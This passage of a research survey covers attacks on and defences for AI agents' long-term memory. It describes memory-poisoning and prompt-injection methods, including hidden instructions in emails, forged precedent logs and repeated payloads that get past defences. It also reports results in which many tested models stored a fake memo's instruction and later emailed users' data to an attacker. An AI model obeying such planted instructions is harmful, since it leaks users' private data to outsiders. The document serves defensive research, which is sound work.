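For systems without usable marks, Shen and colleagues built a guard that looks for retrieved records with the same subject but incompatible content, such as two different spending limits. It withholds the older record, or keeps both and reports the conflict if it cannot tell which is older. An earlier version used the search ranking to guess which record was older. On one system, that version withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%.

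When the system had to notice the change in ordinary text, the finished guard prevented all unsafe actions on mem0 but only reduced them from 364 to 315 in 810 trials on Zep. Across the systems in these tests, it also wrongly withheld 22 of 132 current records. A guard like this is worth adding where revocations aren't marked, but it is a poor substitute for recording them properly.

### Comparing a record with its neighbours

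A-MemGuard looks for bad records by checking whether they lead to different conclusions from the others. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, describe the method:

1. The memory system retrieves several records, normally four.
2. For each record separately, a model works out how it would answer the request using that record. It reduces its reasoning to a short chain, such as "March invoice → send to → accountant".
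3. A language model writes a consensus plan from all the chains and compares each one with it.
4. The software drops any record whose chain disagrees with the consensus. The agent plans its action with the rest.
5. The software saves the rejected chains as "lessons". If a later plan resembles one, the agent receives a warning and revises the plan.

If three records name the accountant and one names the stranger, the check should drop the one that names the stranger. But if the user appointed a new accountant yesterday, the check could also drop the one correct record because three old ones disagree with it. The method relies on most records being good, and it works best when they are also up to date.

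On a health-records agent, A-MemGuard reduced attack success at retrieval from 100% to about 2% or less. The reduction of over 95% that Wei and colleagues report is for this early stage of the attack. Success at the end of the task fell from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and search method. Retrieving eight records instead of four lowered one of the 36% results to 4%, presumably because the good records formed a stronger majority. The check roughly doubled the number of tokens the agent used.

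Other researchers have since obtained very different results. Xiao and colleagues tested it on household tasks where the planted memories were obviously hazardous. *SMSR* (2026) tested a simplified version against a single poisoned record. *SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on newer models. *MAFIA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) disguised its attack as short factual notes about a database. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) includes a small test with 24 records.

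| Test | Effect on attacks | Effect on good records or ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Blocked 98.5% of poisoned cases | No false alarms |
| *SMSR* | 3.8% of attacks succeeded | – |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6-terra | Success fell from 26.7% to 13.1% | Correct answers about past conversations fell from 50.2% to 38.1% |
| Li and colleagues, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Success fell from 10.9% to 7.1% | Correct answers fell from 50.4% to 19.7% |
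| Chen and colleagues | Flagged 75.6% of retrieved poison | Flagged 44.9% of good records |
| *The Misattribution Gap* | Detected 7 of 14 bad records | Blocked 8 of 10 good records |

*SMSR* reports a good result, but its method may also reject genuine memories. The simplified version compares the model's answers with and without memory, and ignores the memory if they differ. The tests used policies of an invented company, which the model could not have known, so the answers always differed when the memory was poisoned. A genuine company policy would presumably make them differ too, and storing facts the model doesn't already know is the main purpose of memory.

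An attacker can also create a false majority. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can write to memory. The attacker added forged logs of an earlier stage validating some patient data, then more logs that cited those as precedent. In every trial, with or without A-MemGuard, the agent imported the data without checking it. A-MemGuard reduced the attack's success rate only from 52% to 46% on a question-answering agent and from 48% to 38% on a shopping agent.

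An outsider who cannot write to memory directly can still try to plant several copies of a payload there, for example by sending each in a separate email. When Li and colleagues planted three paraphrased copies in outside content, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 36.0% of the time despite A-MemGuard. With five copies, the rate was 68.1%. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das look for such coordinated attacks in the records' metadata instead of their content.

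### Allowing a record for some uses only

A read check can be more selective if the software has saved each record's source. In SAFE-Mem, Li and colleagues' system, every stored claim has three labels. The first gives the claim's kind, from description up through preference and rule to permission. The second gives the strongest kind of claim its source can establish, and the third identifies whom the claim covers.

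A record taken from an email is evidence only of what the email said. The check therefore admits the record if the user asks what the stranger wrote about invoices. It withholds the record if the user asks the assistant to send an invoice, because that task requires a user's preference, which an email can't establish. The labels also prevent the assistant from using Ana's preference to decide where to send Ben's invoices.

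Li and colleagues tested this defence on attacks from MPBench, which Dash and colleagues built. The share of attacks that succeeded dropped from 26.7% to 2.6% with GPT-5.6-terra as the agent, and from 49.8% to 6.2% with GPT-4o-mini. Repeating a payload five times made little difference, because no number of emails can establish what the user prefers. The agents also recalled more of what users had asked them to remember than they did with no defence. Under a stricter system that withheld everything derived from outside content, a similar share of attacks succeeded, but the two GPT models recalled only 9.6% of this information.

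When Li and colleagues showed the agent the disallowed records with a "description" label instead of withholding them, attack success rose to 6.2% and 19.6%. This result and the weak result for Shen and colleagues' prompt warning suggest that removing a doubtful record is better than asking the model to treat it carefully.

SAFE-Mem still depends on language models to classify each claim and request correctly. It also isn't designed to stop false claims that need no special authority. If a web page gives the wrong date for a tax deadline, the assistant can still repeat that date and attribute it to the page.

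### Retrieved instructions that the agent does not follow

A poisoned record can look harmless because it may do nothing when the agent retrieves it. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) measured separately whether agents saved a malicious instruction and whether they later obeyed it.

The user first asked the agent to find compliance rules in the company's documents and save them. The documents included a fake compliance memo with an instruction to forward all outgoing email to an outside address. After two unrelated sessions, the user asked the agent to review its stored policies and draft a status email. The agent read its memory through a tool, so the instruction did not have the extra authority of the system prompt.

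Leong tested 29 hosted models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Seven sent the sensitive email to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and another 11 did so less often. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly did not save the instruction in the first place.

GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never sent the email to the attacker in 40 runs each, but the user had asked only for a draft, and these models hardly sent any email. When Leong supplied the text and asked the models to send it, GPT-5.4 included the attacker as a recipient in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in 5 of 20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6 of 20. A read check should therefore not treat a record as safe just because the agent has retrieved it before without harm, since the next task may be the first that gives the agent a reason to act on it.

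Leong also tried defences on nine open models that always saved the instruction. Removing the tool that recalls memories stopped the attack on eight of them. But in separate tests, three other models found the fake memo again in the company's documents and rebuilt the instruction, and attacks succeeded in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs. The collection held only three documents, so the memo was easier to find than it would be in a real company. Still, the email assistant could also rebuild an instruction by searching the inbox for the original email, so when a read check rejects a record, the software should also withhold the email it came from.

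When the agent retrieved the fake memo from the documents, three frontier models flagged it, but a small classifier and two small language models did not. A read check that judges a record's text therefore probably needs a capable model, which makes it slower and more expensive to run at every retrieval.

### The same record, checked many times

A read check runs at every retrieval, so it can catch a record that it missed before. It also covers records that the agent saved before the developer installed the check, and any improvement to the check applies to the whole store at once. But *Before It Persists* points out that such checks act only after the poison is in memory, so every later retrieval also gives the poison another chance to get past the check. As with an action check, one miss can be enough to cause harm.

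Repeated read checks also put good records at risk. If a read check wrongly withholds a good record 5% of the time, independently at each retrieval, there is a 64% chance that it will withhold the record at least once in 20 retrievals. A write check with the same error rate has only a 5% chance of rejecting the record, but the rejection is permanent. Read errors are a bigger problem when a task needs several records. At the 44.9% false alarm rate that Chen and colleagues found, four good records would all get through only about 9% of the time if mistakes were independent. Tests on ordinary conversations would give a better idea of the practical effect.

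The agent may not detect that a record has been withheld, so it could send an invoice using an older one. Shen and colleagues' guard returns withheld records to the application separately, with a reason for each. The email assistant could then ask the user which address is right before sending anything.

A developer can reduce repeated checking by saving each verdict. *MemGuard* (2026), a different system from A-MemGuard, stores a verifier's judgments with each record, along with links to conflicting records, so that retrieval can give doubtful ones less weight. But a saved verdict can become outdated before the agent uses the record, so the software should look up whether the record is still valid at each retrieval. If the agent loads its memory only at the start of a session, the software should look again just before any action that relies on the record, in case the user has since mentioned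 that Dana has left.

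## Write, read and action checks compared on the same attack

Most of the checks described so far were tested against different attacks on different agents, so their results are hard to compare. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tests four defences that interrupt the same attack, also called Trojan Hippo, at different steps. Its benchmark uses a simulated assistant that reads and sends email and remembers its user between sessions.

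### An instruction that waits

The attacker sends the user an email containing a hidden instruction. When the user asks the assistant to read the inbox, the instruction gets into the assistant's memory without the user noticing. Later, perhaps after many ordinary sessions, the user mentions something sensitive, such as their income while asking about a tax return. The stored instruction then makes the assistant email the user's message to the attacker. Because the instruction stays in memory, one email can expose many later conversations.

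The attacker controls the email's sender name, subject and body, but cannot impersonate the user, edit the memory store or change the assistant's instructions. Das and colleagues assume the attacker knows the system prompt, the tools and the kind of memory, since anyone could learn much of this by building a similar assistant. After sending the email, the attacker gets no feedback unless stolen data arrives.

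An automated search generated the emails. A language model proposed variants, the software ran the assistant on each one, and another model scored the result from 1 to 10 and explained how to improve the email. The search kept a varied set of promising emails to avoid narrowing to one idea too early. It ran separately for each topic, memory design and defence, so each defence was tested against emails developed to get past it.

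The search used one case per topic, and the best email was then tested on four new cases per topic with different names and details. The five topics (finance, health, legal matters, tax and identity) give 20 test cases, each run three times, so each success rate is based on 60 runs. Repeating a case adds less evidence than testing a new one. Every rate in the defence results is a multiple of 5%, which is one case in 20, so the difference between 0% and 5% may be a single case.

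### Four kinds of memory

Das and colleagues gave the assistant one of four memory designs:

- **Saved list:** the assistant saves facts with a memory tool, and the software puts the whole list into the system prompt at every turn.
- **Mem0:** a separate model extracts facts from the conversation and merges them with older ones. The software retrieves the ten that best match the user's message.
- **Searchable history:** the software splits past conversations into pieces of 512 characters and retrieves the best eight.
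- **Full history:** everything stays in the context until it is full, and then the software drops the oldest text.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro and no defence, the attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of cases after 100 harmless sessions. Success depended heavily on the order of the sessions but did not steadily decline as their number grew. When Das and colleagues shuffled the 100 sessions 20 times, the attack on the full history always succeeded in 14 orderings and did much worse in the other six. A designer who tests only one history could easily get a misleading result.

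Rates for GPT-5-mini varied more, from 15% with the saved list to 85% with Mem0. Das and colleagues also tried the emails written for GPT-5-mini on the larger GPT-5, without repeating the search. The emails succeeded in 70% of cases with the searchable history and in none with Mem0. The Mem0 result is weak evidence of safety, because a new search aimed at GPT-5 would probably find better emails.

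### Where each defence interrupts the attack

The attack succeeds only if the instruction enters memory, the software retrieves it in a sensitive session, and the assistant sends the data.

Two of the defences stop the first step. One stores only the user's messages and discards tool results and the assistant's replies. It does not work with the saved list, because the model writes those entries itself and an injected instruction can influence what it writes. The other ignores every memory write after an untrusted read, so once the assistant has read or searched the inbox, it cannot save anything to memory until the session ends.

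Another defence shortens stored records to 80 characters, less than a fifth of the average length in a sample of successful attack emails. This is meant to separate the trigger from the instruction, so that a later search retrieves only one of them. It cannot apply to the full history, which has no separate records.

The last defence lets the instruction into memory with a taint label and blocks sending in any session that contains labelled data.

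The table shows results for Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 harmless sessions. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed in brackets by the ordinary and harmonic mean scores for usefulness on harmless tasks.

| Defence | Saved list | Mem0 | Searchable history | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% (74 / 72) | 80% (94 / 93) | 85% (99 / 99) | 100% (86 / 0) |
| Store only user messages | – | 10% (76 / 50) | 5% (89 / 70) | 5% (75 / 0) |
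| Refuse writes after an untrusted read | 0% (54 / 0) | 5% (66 / 0) | 5% (71 / 0) | 0% (57 / 0) |
| Shorten records | 85% (59 / 48) | 20% (79 / 64) | 30% (89 / 88) | – |
| Label data and block sending | 0% (51 / 0) | 0% (65 / 0) | 0% (71 / 0) | 0% (57 / 0) |

Shortening did not protect the saved list. The search found instructions that fit within the limit, and splitting an instruction across entries would not have kept the parts separate, because the software loads the whole list. Shortening worked much better with GPT-5-mini, where the attack success rate was 0% to 15%. Das and colleagues suggest that short injections are harder to write for models with strong safety training.

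When writes were refused, the attack still succeeded in 5% of cases in two designs, even though nothing from the inbox session should have reached memory. It also succeeded in 5% of cases with memory switched off. The email is still in the mailbox, so the assistant may have read it again in the later session. A write check cannot prevent this, but the label rule can, because reading the inbox again also blocks sending.

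### When one kind of task stops working

Usefulness is measured on seven types of task. Some need only facts the user has stated, while others involve recalling an earlier answer, reading the inbox, sending email or a combination of these.

An ordinary mean can stay high even when one type scores zero. The harmonic mean divides the number of types by the sum of the reciprocals of their scores, so a very low score pulls it down sharply, and a score of zero makes it zero.

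Storing only user messages shows the difference. With the searchable history, it reduced success at recalling the assistant's own earlier answers from 95% to 25%. If the other six types all scored 100%, the two means would be:

- ordinary mean: (6 × 100 + 25) / 7 = 89
- harmonic mean: 7 / (6/100 + 1/25) = 70

These match the published scores. If recall fell to zero, the ordinary mean would still be 86, but the harmonic mean would be zero. The harmonic mean would be more informative for a user who often asks the assistant to continue last week's plan.

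A harmonic mean of zero does not show which tasks fail. With the searchable history, refusing writes and blocking labelled sessions both score 71 and 0, but they break different tasks. Refusing writes prevents the assistant from recalling anything it learned in a session where it read the inbox. Blocking labelled sessions lets it recall that information but prevents it from sending email afterwards. The zero may not come from the defence, since the full history scored zero without one.

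### Read checks on the same attack

Shortening is the only one of the four aimed at retrieval, and it does not examine the records, so its weak results are little evidence about read checks in general. Jiang and colleagues, who built PerMIT, reran the benchmark on other models and added two read checks that do examine the records. A-MemGuard drops records that lead to different conclusions from their neighbours. The other check, an auditor, is a language model that judges each retrieved record separately and drops suspicious ones.

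The table gives their results with the searchable history for two of the more vulnerable models:

| Defence | Kimi-K2.5: attacks | Kimi-K2.5: usefulness | Gemma 4 31B: attacks | Gemma 4 31B: usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 68 / 54 | 60% | 98 / 98 |
| Store only user messages | 0% | 63 / 40 | 5% | 82 / 0 |
| Refuse writes after an untrusted read | 0% | 32 / 0 | 0% | 67 / 0 |
| Shorten records | 10% | 56 / 44 | 20% | 88 / 87 |
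| Label data and block sending | 0% | 48 / 0 | 0% | 67 / 0 |
| A-MemGuard | 70% | 66 / 51 | 55% | 97 / 96 |
| Auditor | 0% | 68 / 55 | 0% | 94 / 93 |

The auditor looks like the best choice here, because it stopped every attack and barely reduced the assistant's usefulness. However, the attack emails were written for an undefended assistant, and nobody had rewritten them to get past the auditor. DataFilter, which also uses a language model to judge content, lost most of its protection once attackers adapted. The auditor also let through 5% of attacks on GLM-5.

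Some newer models resisted these emails without any defence. No attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5 with any of the memory designs. GPT-5's result with borrowed emails is a reason not to rely too heavily on this resistance.

### Blocking by label, step by step

The label rule is a form of information-flow control, which restricts where data may go by tracking where it came from. It never judges whether an email looks malicious:

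1. Each session starts without a label.
2. If the assistant reads or searches the inbox, the software labels the session as untrusted until it ends.
3. Every record saved to memory receives the session's current label.
4. If the software retrieves a labelled record in a later session, it labels that session too.
5. Before the assistant sends, replies to or forwards an email, the software checks the session's label. If the session is untrusted, the software refuses the call and gives the assistant a fixed error message.

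Suppose the email assistant follows this rule for four days:

| Request | What the software does | Can the assistant send? |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: "Summarize my inbox" | Labels the session, then labels the record "User wants invoices forwarded to this address" | No |
| Tuesday: "Send the March invoice to our accountant" | Retrieves that record and labels the session | No |
| Wednesday: "Tell Dana the meeting is at three" | Retrieves Dana's address, which the user typed in a session with no label | Yes |
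| Thursday: "Answer the supplier's question about delivery" | Labels the session when the assistant opens the supplier's email | No |

The rule stops the stranger on both Monday and Tuesday, whereas a write check would do so only on Tuesday. But the rule also blocks an invoice to the real accountant on Tuesday and an ordinary reply to an honest supplier on Thursday. The assistant can write a draft, but the user has to send it.

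Das and colleagues prove that the rule provides non-interference, meaning that untrusted input cannot affect a protected output, which here is the email that the assistant sends. A stranger's text can affect an email only if it is in the context of the session that sends the email. If the assistant read the text from the inbox, doing so labeled the session. If the software retrieved the text from memory, an earlier session that contained it must have saved it. That session had a label, so the record has one too, and retrieving it labels the new session. The same reasoning covers any number of sessions in between, so an email can leave only from a session that the text never reached.

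The proof assumes that labels are never lost when a model rewrites text. Labelling everything a session saves makes this easier, because the software does not have to work out which sentence came from which email. It still has to keep the labels afterwards. When Mem0 merges two facts, the result must be labelled if either fact was. An overnight job that tidies the memory store could break the guarantee by saving an unlabelled paraphrase of the stranger's claim.

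The guarantee also does not stop the assistant from telling its user something false, and it does not cover text that the user pastes from an email, which counts as trusted. A stranger can also cause unnecessary blocks by planting records that match many ordinary requests. This is worst with the saved list, because the software loads the whole list every time, so a single labelled fact would stop the assistant from sending anything in later sessions until someone removed it.

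### A missing label in the code

The label rule reduced successful attacks to zero in every test by Das and colleagues, but Jiang and colleagues later found an error in the benchmark's program. When they ran the benchmark with GLM-5, attacks got past the rule in 2 of 20 cases with the saved list and 2 of 20 with Mem0.

The assistant has one tool that reads the whole inbox and another that searches it. The program kept the session's label in two places. The search tool updated one, but the check on outgoing email used the other. In all four successful attacks, the assistant had read untrusted mail, but the check still treated the session as clean. The logs do not show whether the instruction came from memory or from an email the assistant had just found.

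This is consistent with the proof, which assumes that every untrusted read sets the label. But the proof covers only the rule, so the program still needs testing, especially when several tools can read the same data.

### Confirming the exact text

The label rule has to block whole sessions because the model has read untrusted text and could have been influenced by any of it. PerMIT keeps that text away from the main model, much as CaMeL does, and releases individual pieces after someone confirms them. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the March invoice to the address in the accountant's last email:

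1. The software stores the email as untrusted and gives the main model only a reference to it.
2. A second model, which has no tools, searches the untrusted store. The main model receives a reference to the result but cannot read the address.
3. The main model proposes sending the invoice and uses the reference as the recipient.
4. The software looks up the address and displays it with its source.
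5. If the user accepts, the software sends the email and stores a trusted copy of the address for use with the sending tool. Otherwise, it sends nothing.

The assistant can therefore use information from an email and still send something, which the label rule forbids. But someone has to confirm before it sends, and has to notice if the address is the stranger's.

Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this design. Under the first, Action Integrity, every input to a sensitive tool must be either text the user typed or text the user approved, character for character, for that tool.

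The second, Reasoning Integrity, covers the agent's behaviour across two runs with the same user input, starting point and random choices, but different untrusted content. If both runs show the user the same things to confirm and the user makes the same decisions, the main model behaves identically in both. Hidden text can therefore affect the agent only by changing what the user sees or decides.

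Jiang and colleagues used Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check both theorems for the single-user case. Some of the proofs about handling many values at once, and all of the proofs about memory shared between users, were not checked in Lean.

Both theorems assume that the software labels sources correctly, never alters stored text and displays it accurately. Action Integrity also assumes that whoever accepts a value intends to use it with that tool. Lean verified a mathematical model of PerMIT, so an error like the one in the benchmark's label code could still occur in a real installation.

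An approval in PerMIT covers one value with one tool, whatever the purpose, date or other inputs. If the user approved Dana's address in March, the assistant could use it again in July, after Dana had left. It could also combine an address approved for one email with confidential text approved for another. Kodathala and colleagues avoid this by tying each approval to the complete call, but the user then has to approve every email.

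Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT with four main models and different ways of making the decision. The ranges below cover all four models:

| Who decides | Attacks that succeeded | Usefulness (harmonic mean) | Harmless confirmations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, since the software accepts everything | 0–10% | 86–96 | – |
| A simulated user who is always right | 0% | 86–96 | 0% |
| The agent's own model | 0% | 79–90 | 9–14% |
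| One of two small separate models | 0% | 50–80 | 8–32% |

The usefulness scores are much better than those of the label rule, which had a harmonic mean of zero on every model. The security result is harder to interpret because the tests gave the decision-maker little to catch. Attacks rarely succeeded even when the software accepted everything, partly because the second model sometimes refused the attack or returned clean text.

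Jiang and colleagues also did not search for emails designed to fool the models making the decision. An attacker who knew about PerMIT would try to make the stranger's address look convincing on the confirmation screen. People may not do much better than a small model, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's paid testers approved. If users approve nearly everything, PerMIT's results will be closer to the first row of the table.

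A simpler defence can also be more useful. With GPT-5.4, the auditor on the searchable history stopped every attack and scored 92 and 91 for usefulness, compared with 83 and 79 for PerMIT when GPT-5.4 made its own decisions. The auditor offers no guarantee, but a designer who already trusts a model to judge the confirmations should compare the two.

### Following a label through rewritten text

In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) let the model read everything and try to make the labels more precise. Their system signs each memory record so that any change to the record or its label can be detected. A signature alone does not help with the stranger's email, because the assistant itself summarizes the email and correctly signs the summary.

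MemLineage therefore also stores each record's parents, which are the records that were in the context when the assistant wrote it. Each parent has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the new record. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted text to 3 for outside text, and a new record *c* gets its level from its parents *p*:

level(*c*) = the highest level(*p*) among parents with weight *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ

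The designer chooses the threshold τ. If no parent has a weight above it, the record counts as trusted.

Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label survives any number of rewrites as long as every link in the chain has a weight above τ. The proof applies the rule one link at a time, so the hard part is assigning the right weights. Suppose a language model assigns weights of 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22 to five successive rewrites. If τ is 0.3, the label survives four rewrites and disappears at the fifth, after which the stranger's claim counts as trusted.

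The label can also disappear if the software fails to record a parent, or if an attacker gets the model to give the stranger's email a low weight. A designer can avoid low weights by giving every record in the context a weight of 1, but the labels then spread about as widely as they do under the session rule. To deal with missing parents, the agent could refuse sensitive actions based on records with no known parent. However, this would also block a reminder the user entered directly, unless the user confirmed it again.

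MemLineage is useful mostly because of its action check, which can examine each input to a tool instead of the whole session. For example, a payment can go ahead if the recipient comes from a trusted bill, even with a stranger's note in the context. If the model proposes the recipient from the note, the software can replace it with the one from the bill. In 13 constructed cases that mixed trusted and untrusted text, a rule that blocked the whole context let none of the intended actions through. Checking each input let nine through and rejected every value the attacker supplied.

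This would let the email assistant answer the supplier on Thursday, provided the address came from a trusted contact list. It should also stop an attack like Trojan Hippo, where the recipient's address comes from the attacker, although Ouyang and Hou did not run that benchmark. But the model has still read the supplier's email, which could influence the reply's wording or which private details it includes. Checking only the recipient gives up the session rule's protection against this.

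The evidence for MemLineage is still thin. Its main results come from scripted tests without a language model. In those tests, signatures stopped one of three kinds of attack and the full system stopped all three. With real models, an undefended GPT-5.3-Codex made the forbidden call in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. Neither did so with MemLineage, but Ouyang and Hou calculate that zero in 20 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%.

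Another test used six banking tasks and an agent deliberately set up to trust tool output. All six attacks succeeded without a defence, and none succeeded with MemLineage. The agent completed two of the six tasks when the software only blocked bad calls, and four when the software replaced the attacker's values. The test supplied the correct bill details as trusted data, but a real assistant would have to get them from a reliable source, such as the bank's own records.

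MemLineage also depends on the machine that runs it, the signing keys and the model being trustworthy. Most importantly, the software must record the right parents, because an incomplete history produces the wrong label even if its signature is valid.

### How the choice depends on the assistant's work

A defence causes little disruption if it breaks only tasks that users rarely need. Das and colleagues therefore recommend weighting each type of task by how often it occurs, and they calculate scores for three patterns of use.

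The invented workloads below illustrate the method with the searchable history. They use the losses measured with Gemini 3.1 Pro and assume that every unaffected task succeeds.

| Share of requests | Reply assistant | Inbox researcher | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an email and answer it | 60% | 0% | 10% |
| Recall something from an earlier inbox session | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| Recall something from such a session and send email | 5% | 0% | 5% |
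| Recall the assistant's earlier answers | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Other tasks | 25% | 40% | 40% |

Multiplying each share by the success rate that remains under a defence gives the following totals:

| Defence | Reply assistant | Inbox researcher | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store only user messages | 96% | 85% | 70% |
| Refuse writes after an untrusted read | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Label data and block sending | 35% | 100% | 85% |

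The label rule is the best choice for the inbox researcher, because it gives the strongest protection and the researcher never sends email. For an assistant that mostly answers mail, the rule would be close to useless unless users sent the drafts themselves. Storing only user messages suits that assistant better, but 5% of attacks in the benchmark still succeeded, and it would not stop an injected instruction from taking effect on the day it arrived.

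The choice is closer for the planner. It completes slightly more tasks when writes are refused, but the label rule provides the guarantee. If the plans contain medical or financial details, the extra protection is probably worth losing 5% of the tasks.

Das and colleagues found no public data on how people divide their requests between such tasks, so a designer has to get the shares from the assistant's own logs. Those logs should predate any defence, because users soon stop asking for things the assistant refuses to do.

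## Removing contamination from stored memory

Checks miss some bad records, so a designer also needs a way to clean the store afterwards. Suppose the stranger's claim entered the email assistant's memory on a Monday, and three weeks later the user notices that an invoice went to the wrong address. The repair has five steps:

1. Stop all writes to memory, including those the software makes during compaction, at the end of a session or overnight. Pause running sessions and copy the store as evidence.
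2. Find the bad record, the email it came from and everything the agent wrote while using it.
3. Quarantine all of these, which means keeping them for investigation but hiding them from retrieval.
4. Delete each record, restore an earlier version of it, or rebuild it from sources that are still good.
5. Test that the assistant now behaves differently, then allow writes again.

Quarantine comes before repair because the agent could otherwise keep using the bad records during the repair. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows this order. It returns a rebuilt record to service only after the record passes its tests and the software has repaired everything it depends on.

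### Why deleting the first record is often not enough

After three weeks, the claim may exist in several forms. The assistant may have saved "Sent the March invoice to the new address", a summary may repeat the address, and a skill for sending invoices may include it. Deleting the original leaves all of these in place. When Zhao and colleagues deleted, corrected or replaced source records in six existing memory systems, 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected records remained available to the agent.

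A running session also keeps what it has read. In *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an agent learned that a user wanted to avoid a certain provider, and the user then withdrew this preference. When choosing between two similar providers, an agent that had never known the preference avoided that provider 32% of the time. After the researchers deleted only the memory record, the agent avoided it every time. When they removed the original text from the session but left the agent's own notes, the agent still avoided it 80% of the time. It never mentioned the preference, so a search of its answers would not have revealed the problem.

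Skills can spread a mistake further because an agent may derive new skills from a faulty one. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) let an agent save skills from its own work for five rounds without checking them. Its success rate on 50 command-line tasks peaked at 62.3% in the third round and fell to 50.0% by the fifth. Removing the eight skills the researchers identified as harmful recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 percentage points lost, while also removing everything derived from those skills recovered 6.7. One harmful skill, about git conflicts, had influenced two later skills for merging and rebasing code. When the researchers removed the first skill, the other two remained, and the agent kept failing four of seven git tasks.

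Nobody attacked this agent, and with 50 tasks the third-round peak may have been partly luck. Shang and colleagues' conclusion that no later repair can restore the lost performance seems too strong. Restoring a saved copy of the third-round library would have brought back the 105 skills that produced the peak, though it would also have removed the 74 added since.

### What the software must record beforehand

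Nobody can trace the stranger's claim through the store unless the software kept the necessary information when it wrote each record:

| Information | How it helps the repair |
|---|---|
| Source, such as the email or user message | Separates the stranger's claim from the user's words and finds other records from the same email |
| Time, session and step | Shows which saved copy of the store predates the bad record |
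| Version, with the old text kept | Lets the software restore a good address that a bad update replaced |
| Parent records, as in MemLineage | Finds summaries, skills and decisions that relied on the bad record |
| Actions that followed | Finds emails sent and files changed |

The parent links have to be nearly complete. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, losing 1% of the links left 17.7% of the affected records available to the agent, and losing 5% left 61.8%. If every affected record depended on a chain of 19 links, the chance of at least one link being missing would be 1 − 0.99<sup>19</sup>, or 17.4%, in the first case and 62.3% in the second, close to the test results. Real chains vary in length, but the calculation shows how losing a few links can leave many affected records available.

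Recording too many parents causes the opposite problem, because a repair then erases good information too. LinEra, a system from Lin and colleagues, makes a deleted source's recorded descendants unreadable. Deleting 1% of conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the model summarized whole sessions, but 3.8% when it summarized four turns at a time. An assistant that writes one long summary per session will therefore lose much more good information in a repair than one that writes several short ones.

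### Restoring a snapshot or removing selected records

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a snapshot, which is a copy of the whole store, at every memory write, and a user can ask in ordinary language to restore an earlier one. This method needs no parent links, because restoring a snapshot removes everything the agent wrote after it, including any copies of the bad record.

Restoring a snapshot also deletes the good records saved after it was taken. Suppose the assistant saved 60 records in the three weeks after the stranger's email, and four of them, including the original, contain the false claim. Restoring Monday's snapshot loses the other 56. Removing selected records can keep all 56, but if one parent link is missing, a bad record stays in memory.

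Restoring a snapshot can also bring back information deleted since it was taken. For example, a snapshot taken before the user asked the assistant to forget a home address still contains that address. Lin and colleagues therefore require later deletions and changes in access rights to remain in force after a restore. The software needs to keep a list of these changes outside the snapshot and apply it before the agent can read anything.

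Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, compared several repairs on 150 simulated tasks in shopping, travel and customer support. Each agent had already given a wrong answer because of a faulty memory, and the repair system knew which memory was at fault. Their own method works as follows:

1. It follows the recorded links from the faulty memory to every claim, plan, action and record that depended on it.
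2. It keeps any of these that also have support from an unaffected source.
3. It deletes the faulty memory and quarantines derived records that have no other support and still contain its false details.
4. It reruns only the affected steps that the final answer needs.

The table gives the results with GPT-4o. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Repair | Answer corrected | Good memories kept | Error returned later, among corrected cases | Model calls | Corrected and stayed correct |
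|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 0% | 19.7% | 4.0 | 33% |
| Delete every retrieved record | 34.0% | 78.9% | 43.1% | 4.1 | 19% |
| Let a language model plan the repair | 77.3% | 100% | 12.1% | 9.8 | 68% |
| Follow links, rerun affected steps | 85.3% | 100% | 26.6% | 5.7 | 63% |
| Follow links, rerun nearly every step | 84.0% | 100% | 7.1% | 24.0 | 78% |

Following the links and rerunning only the affected steps corrected the most answers immediately, but the error returned in about a quarter of those cases when the agent repeated the request using the repaired store. Rerunning nearly every step gave the most lasting repair but took about four times as many model calls. The extra calls are probably justified for a memory that controls where invoices go.

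The comparison provides less evidence about derived records. The method considered removing 143 of them, but 141 had other support, and it quarantined none. The test for support is also lenient, because one unaffected source is enough even if it covers only part of the record. If a record contains a payment date from a signed contract and an address from the stranger, the method would keep the whole record because of the contract. The email assistant should therefore require separate support for the address.

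The comparison also cleared all memory instead of restoring a snapshot, so it does not measure what a recent snapshot would preserve. A designer could combine the two methods by restoring the last snapshot from before the stranger's email, then adding back later records whose sources and parents are all trusted. If some links to sources or parents are missing, this approach loses good records instead of keeping bad ones.

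### How well agents repair their own memory

*MEMSECBENCH* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) followed the same harmful content from storage to consequence to repair. It tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, with four memory systems and three models, and ran 310 cases on each of the 24 combinations. The memory systems were each agent's own files, Mem0, a version of Mem0 that links records about the same people and topics, and A-MEM.

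Each case has seven checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | What it tests | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Write operation | The memory tool accepted a write | 91.1% of all cases |
| Persistence | The store contained the harmful meaning | 84.2% of all cases |
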